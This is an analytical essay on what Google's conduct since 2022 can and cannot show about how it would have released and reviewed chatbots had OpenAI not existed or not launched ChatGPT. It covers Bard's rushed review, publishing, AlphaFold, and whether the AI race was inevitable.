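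Without OpenAI, Google might also have kept more of its researchers. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that Hassabis, Jeff Dean, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were all at Google at one point. Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, left to help found OpenAI, and Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. If both had stayed, Google's models might have been better and its competitors weaker. Better models would have made a launch easier, but weaker competitors would have made it less urgent, and it is unclear which effect would have been larger. Sutskever and Amodei might also have grown frustrated and left anyway, as Shazeer did.

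The technology would probably have come more slowly. Google's researchers had looked to GPT-3 when they studied how LaMDA improved with size. The version of RLHF that made chatbots more presentable grew out of a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI did much of the work of applying it to language models. Pichai gives the lack of an RLHF-trained model as a reason LaMDA was not ready in 2022, so without OpenAI, Google might have taken longer to make a chatbot it was willing to release. But DeepMind's researchers had worked on the method from the beginning, so they could have developed it further themselves.

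All of these changes point towards a later launch except the extra staff, which could have made it earlier or later. A delay of years is plausible in this scenario, but not if OpenAI had merely skipped ChatGPT. The evidence doesn't support a specific length for the delay. Hassabis's ten or twenty years would have needed nearly everyone in the field to agree to go slowly. Hinton doubted that anyone could arrange even a pause, because he thought China would carry on if Western companies stopped.

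Google would probably have built powerful language models without OpenAI, since it already had the transformer and had built Meena before GPT-3 came out. People often add that Google would have released such models to the public at about the same time, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because the company had a chatbot for nearly three years before ChatGPT and never opened it for general use. Altman's argument in 2015 depended only on Google being able to build the models, because he was worried about who would develop AI first. Anyone who defends OpenAI by saying the public race would have started anyway also has to show that Google would have released them.

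## Which parts of Google's conduct can still serve as evidence?

Much of what Google has done since November 2022 was a reaction to OpenAI or other competitors, so it does not directly show what Google would have done without them. Some of it is still useful evidence. In the example of the two bakeries, a visitor who arrives after the first bakery has cut its price to $2.50 doesn't know the old price. But if she knows that a new shop pushes prices down, she can conclude that the old price was at least $2.50.

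If OpenAI could not have influenced something Google did, that conduct shows what Google would have done anyway. If OpenAI probably influenced it and the direction of the influence is clear, the conduct gives an upper or lower limit on what Google would have done without OpenAI. If the influence could have gone either way, the conduct shows nothing about a Google without OpenAI.

### Grading the evidence

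The table assumes that OpenAI existed but did not release ChatGPT.

| Conduct | What it can show | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release dates | Bard's date is a limit: Google would not have opened a general chatbot before 21 March 2023. Dates since 2024 show nothing. | A popular competitor makes a company launch its first product sooner. Later launches had many causes. |
| Pre-release review | A lower limit on care: Google would have reviewed a chatbot like Bard at least as thoroughly. | Hurry shortens review. |
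| Company structure | Google's refusal to make DeepMind independent shows what it would have done. The merger gives only an earliest date. | The refusal came 19 months before ChatGPT, and the merger came five months after it. |
| Publishing | A lower limit on openness | Google's head of AI reportedly named OpenAI as a reason to publish less. |
| Spending on chips and data centres | An upper limit, but too high to be useful | Competition raised spending, and so did demand from cloud customers. |
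| Basic research | Research before ChatGPT shows what Google would have done. Research since then shows nothing. | Google now has far more chips but directs them more centrally, and the net effect is unknown. |
| Safety policies | Policies since 2023 show nothing. | Competitors can make a company's rules stricter or looser. |
| Protein structures and weather | Shows how Google treats research that does not threaten its main business | OpenAI was not the rival in either field. |

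Treating Google's actual release dates as the earliest it would have launched without OpenAI assumes that competition makes a company launch sooner. That assumption is safe for Bard, because nobody has claimed that ChatGPT delayed it, but not for recent models. By 2026 competitors had raised the standard for coding, which may be one reason Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google's publishing record is harder to use as evidence of what it would have done if OpenAI had never existed. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that OpenAI's founders presented Google as an evil, profit-making company and promised AI that everyone would share. After Ilya Sutskever left Google to join them, Google may have let its researchers publish freely partly so that they would stay. If so, its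 openness before 2022 was partly a response to OpenAI.

Google started writing rules for AI without a competitor prompting it. It published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work for the US military. In February 2025 it removed the document's pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, whose similar policies came first, Google might have written its Frontier Safety Framework later or not at all, or it might have written a stricter one.

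### Protein structures and weather

AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein system, is the best example of what Google's researchers did without OpenAI as a rival. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Mallaby says that after two years DeepMind had the best system of its kind, and the scientist leading the team wanted to declare victory and move on. Hassabis sat in on the team's meetings to hear whether people still had plenty of new ideas. He decided they did and replaced the leader, and DeepMind had an answer by 2020. A company that cared only about beating its competitors would probably have stopped when it was ahead.

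DeepMind then gave the results away. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use it (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis called giving it away "obviously the right thing to do" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

DeepMind shared less of its work once it could make money from it. Google's parent company set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use the technology to find new medicines. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they did not release the code, and many scientists complained. DeepMind made the code available for academic use six months later. The new limits on publishing language-model research may have influenced the decision to withhold it, but Isomorphic's business is enough to explain it. So Google might also have become more secretive about language models once it began to sell them, even if OpenAI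 had not been reading its papers.

Google was more open about weather forecasting than about language models. DeepMind described its forecasting model GraphCast in December 2022 and released the code in 2023, the year in which Google restricted its language-model papers. Huawei and Nvidia had built competing weather models, so competition alone did not make Google secretive. The difference is probably that nobody could use a weather model to take customers from Google Search.

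The same difference limits what these projects can show about chatbots. AlphaFold and GraphCast could not insult the public or reduce the number of searches, so Google had little reason to hold them back. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is a closer comparison because its mistakes can hurt people. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo did not offer the general public rides without a driver until 2020. But a fatal crash is much easier to blame on a company than bad advice from a chatbot, and regulators watch cars more closely. Waymo shows that Alphabet can be patient with a risky product when the harm would be obvious.

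### Did OpenAI start the race?

One view is that Google's haste shows OpenAI started a race that would not otherwise have happened. Information Matters (2023) wrote that Google had plans for LaMDA but felt no pressure to rush until ChatGPT appeared. At ChatGPT's third anniversary, Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* said OpenAI had "accidentally started an arms race". According to a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby's book argues that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

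In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people who feared an AI race had hoped that DeepMind, as the first big AI company, would go slowly and get everything right. Then, he wrote, Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan".

These writers are right that ChatGPT made Google hurry, but their assumption that no other company would have done so is weak. If Google changed course within weeks because one competitor had a popular chatbot, it would probably have done the same for another company's. Stronger evidence that Google was reacting to a competitor therefore makes it more likely that Google would have reacted to a different one.

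OpenAI also seems to have been reacting to competitors when it released ChatGPT. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, noted a press report that OpenAI released it mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI had heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Both accounts are second-hand, but if OpenAI was worried about competitors, as both suggest, some of the pressure existed before ChatGPT. This helps to excuse the release, but it is a poor defence of OpenAI's founding, because most of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

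Alexander's hope for one careful laboratory was already fragile before OpenAI existed, because at least three rich buyers wanted a leading AI laboratory. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Mark Zuckerberg and Musk both tried to buy DeepMind around the time Google did, nearly two years before OpenAI was founded.

Alexander also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had moved from 2043 to 2031. He blamed OpenAI for using up the time left for safety research, though he thought the forecasters had overreacted. But many forecasters probably first understood in 2022 how good language models already were, and they would have revised their dates whenever they found out, even if AI progress had not sped up. The shift therefore overstates how much OpenAI shortened the time left for safety research.

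Google's later mistakes are weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than its rush to launch Bard. Briefly's *The tables have turned* describes the AI search answer that advised putting glue on pizza as a clear sign that Google was taking risks to counter ChatGPT. But Google had been testing AI answers in search for a year by then, and Bing's chatbot, perhaps a more direct threat to search, had come out after ChatGPT. The episode shows that Google was willing to accept errors, but not that ChatGPT in particular was the reason.

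### Was the race coming anyway?

The opposite view is that Google's launch of Bard within four months of ChatGPT shows the technology was ready, so a race was coming whatever OpenAI did. People make this argument about the industry in general more often than about Bard's date. The *Book review* says Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though the reviewer was not convinced. Amodei's claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" relies on the same idea. People on AI safety forums have also argued that the public was bound to find out soon how good language models had become.

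Google could launch Bard that quickly because it already had LaMDA. The speed of the launch is evidence that Google had the technology, but not that it was already planning to release a product. Similarly, a hospital that starts its emergency generator within ten seconds of a power cut must already have had a working generator, but it may have had no plan to switch it on before the power failed.

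The speed of Google's launch is therefore very weak evidence for either view. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that, in November 2022, Google was about to launch a chatbot or had no plan to. Because Google already had LaMDA, a launch within four months of ChatGPT might have had a 90% chance in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. Bard's quick arrival should then raise their probability that Google was about to launch from 50% to only 53%.

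Google's emergency measures that winter are more informative, because a company about to launch anyway would have needed them less. If Google had a 30% chance of taking such measures when it was about to launch and an 80% chance when it was not, the probability that it was about to launch falls from 53% to about 30%. These numbers are invented, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

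Mallaby's book also includes the argument that a race was inevitable because rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop American companies from racing. The reviewer was unsure whether this was Mallaby's view or Hassabis's, and pointed out that hostile countries have agreed to treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. The reviewer also thought that Musk and Altman had triggered the race for reasons unrelated to China. The chatbots that Chinese technology companies released in 2023 can't settle whether a race was inevitable, because Quartz says those companies, like Google, rushed to build them after ChatGPT.

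*The ChatGPT Moment*, a 2026 essay on what would have happened without ChatGPT, takes a position between these two. It argues that some breakthrough would eventually have made the public notice AI, but possibly much later. In the meantime, companies and governments would have used AI on people who had no direct experience of it. The essay also doubts that safety research would have had more support, since the danger would have seemed abstract. These are good reasons not to count every month of delay as a benefit.

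The essay's weak step is to assume that Google's secrecy would have lasted, even though Microsoft, Meta and Character.AI were all working on chatbots by late 2022. The essay describes a world without OpenAI better than one in which OpenAI only delayed ChatGPT.

### How typical is Google of profit-driven firms?

Google makes a lot of money and wants to make more, but it differs from other companies in ways that affect what its behaviour can show about them.

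Google's search monopoly gave it a strong reason to wait. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) points out that Google has far more cash and distribution than OpenAI and Anthropic, "but also a vast empire it has to defend". Meta and Microsoft had much less search revenue to lose and were bolder with language models in 2022, though they were just as interested in profit. Google's caution before ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to how careful a typical large technology company would have been.

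The monopoly also paid for years of unprofitable research at DeepMind. Peter Thiel, the laboratory's first big investor, stopped funding it because his partners kept asking where the product was, according to Mallaby's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. Google then spent nearly a billion dollars a year on it. An ordinary start-up with DeepMind's plans would have had to sell something or close, so Google's spending is evidence of what a very rich firm can do.

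The founders' control of Alphabet's votes protects Google from shareholders who want quick profits, but the founders could have used their votes either to slow down Google's work on AI or to speed it up. One of them, Larry Page, once said it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, according to the *Book review*.

DeepMind's founders wanted to advance science and prevent AI from doing great harm, which makes Google look less like an ordinary company. Hassabis told Manyika that he works best as a scientist who forms and tests hypotheses, though he also wants practical results (Hassabis and Manyika 2026). But such aims were common in the industry. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity.

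DeepMind's aims had limited influence inside Google. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists the Independent Review Panel for DeepMind Health among a series of failed attempts to govern AI. The panel was made up of outside experts whom DeepMind had invited to examine its work with hospitals. It ended after Google decided in 2018 to take over the health work itself. No chatbot was involved and OpenAI was not competing for hospitals, so the decision is evidence that Google would put its own organization ahead of outside oversight even without pressure from OpenAI. The effect on patients may have been small, but DeepMind's founders later asked for a similar arrangement on a larger scale and did not get it.

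Hassabis's scientific outlook did not keep him out of the race either. He said "This is war" when Mallaby visited him soon after ChatGPT's release.

Google had more reasons to hold back than most profit-driven firms, and it could wait longer. If even Google hurried when a competitor became popular, other profit-driven firms would presumably have hurried too. But Google's long caution is weak evidence of whether a company with nothing to protect would have waited.

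### Do all firms respond to rivals?

An economist might object that every firm responds to its rivals, so a hypothetical Google without rivals is not a useful baseline. For example, we don't consider a bakery's prices unnatural just because it competes with another bakery across the street.

But the baseline still includes the rivals Google would have had if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, or had not existed. The question is whether their products would have come later, attracted fewer people, or left Google more time to test its own.

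Google's history also shows that a rival's existence is not enough to make it react. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind was "super chill" about OpenAI at the start and did not really worry until ChatGPT. He may be exaggerating, but Google's release decisions fit his account. Google changed its behaviour when a rival had a product that millions of people used. "Google with rivals" therefore covers several different situations, and the difference between them has to be estimated.

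The objection has some force against using Google's caution in 2021 to predict what Google would do today. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, Google would still be competing with OpenAI, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, so its present conduct would be a better guide. The older evidence is useful for judging decisions made before the competition became intense, such as founding OpenAI or releasing ChatGPT.

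### Is Google free of the reaction now that it has caught up?

Another objection is that although Google was reacting in 2023, it no longer is, so its recent conduct shows its real preferences. Google did look stronger by the spring of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported that the number of regular users of the Gemini chatbot had more than doubled in a year to 900 million, and that Google was quickly finding ways to make advertising more profitable with AI.

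But a company in the lead can still be reacting to a competitor. Suppose the first bakery responds to the newcomer by cutting its price to $2.40, and wins back all its customers. It is now ahead, but it would not be charging $2.40 if the newcomer had never opened. If it raised its price again, it would lose customers to the newcomer.

The lead in AI had also changed hands so often by late 2025 that Quartz compared the race to musical chairs, and Google fell behind again a few months after Gemini 3. A company that expects to lose its lead within months has about as much reason to hurry as one that is catching up. Hassabis thought the pressure remained. In June 2026, while he still ran Google DeepMind, Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories.

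Some of what Google did in a hurry has also become permanent, including the merger and the AI answers in search, and its data centres will last for years. Google caught up, but the race changed the company, so its present choices start from a different place than they would have otherwise.

The objection is right that ChatGPT itself explains less and less of what Google does. This makes Google's recent conduct a worse guide to how it would have behaved without ChatGPT, because there are more influences to remove from the picture.

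Recent conduct is still evidence of what Google does under heavy competition when it has a model it considers dangerous. Google held Gemini 4 Argon back from the public for 13 days while selected security partners used it. Competition would tend to shorten such a delay, so Google would probably have waited at least 13 days under less pressure. But the US government also had a voluntary process for access to such models, so it is unclear how much of the caution was Google's own.

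### Worked case: Bard's shortened review

Suppose someone wants to know how carefully Google would have reviewed a chatbot without OpenAI, and their best evidence is the disputed review of Bard.

Google's hurry was very probably a reaction to ChatGPT, since the orders to fast-track AI projects came after the chatbot's release.

The direction of the effect is also clear. A company in a hurry has a reason to test for less time and accept worse results, and nobody has suggested that ChatGPT made Google review Bard more strictly. So without ChatGPT, Google would have reviewed a similar chatbot at least as carefully as it reviewed Bard.

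The gap could be large on some measures. If Google's fairness score is the share of test answers that pass, Jen Gennai's suggestion of settling for 80 or 85% instead of 99% meant accepting 15 or 20 failures per hundred answers instead of one. But Google may not have applied the lower figure to Bard, and her group might have missed the 99% target anyway. The figures show how far one official was willing to lower the standard, but they don't measure how much worse Bard was.

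Without ChatGPT, Google might still have reviewed its chatbot poorly, because its reviewers were fairly weak before ChatGPT too. Extra time might not have fixed the errors, since Google had measured LaMDA's false claims by January 2022 and Bard was still producing false claims more than a year later. If Google had launched two to six months later than it did, it might have done a longer review, or the same review on a better model.

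The lower limit also holds only if Google faced no other popular chatbot. If Microsoft had released its new Bing first, Google's executives might have given similar orders a few months later, and the review of Google's chatbot might have been just as short. If OpenAI had never existed, such orders would probably have come later still, but nobody can say how much later. In both cases, the evidence supports the conclusion that Google would have been at least as careful for as long as it felt safe from competitors.

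Bard's review also does not show how Google would have treated a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the reviewers were worried about bias, falsehoods and dangerous advice to ordinary users. In the hurry, managers may have become used to overruling reviewers in general, or they may have overruled them this time only because they thought a weak chatbot could not do much damage. Google's later rules for severe risks suggest that it sees those risks as different from ordinary harms, but it wrote the rules after the race had begun.

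OpenAI's defenders would be arguing in a circle if they cited Bard's review as proof that Google was careless and that the world needed a more responsible company in the lead, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT caused much of that carelessness. Anthropic is in a better position to make the argument, since it had no public product when Google cut the review short. But if the rumour in Mallaby's book is true, fear of Anthropic helped bring ChatGPT out early, so Anthropic had a small, unintended part in shortening the review.
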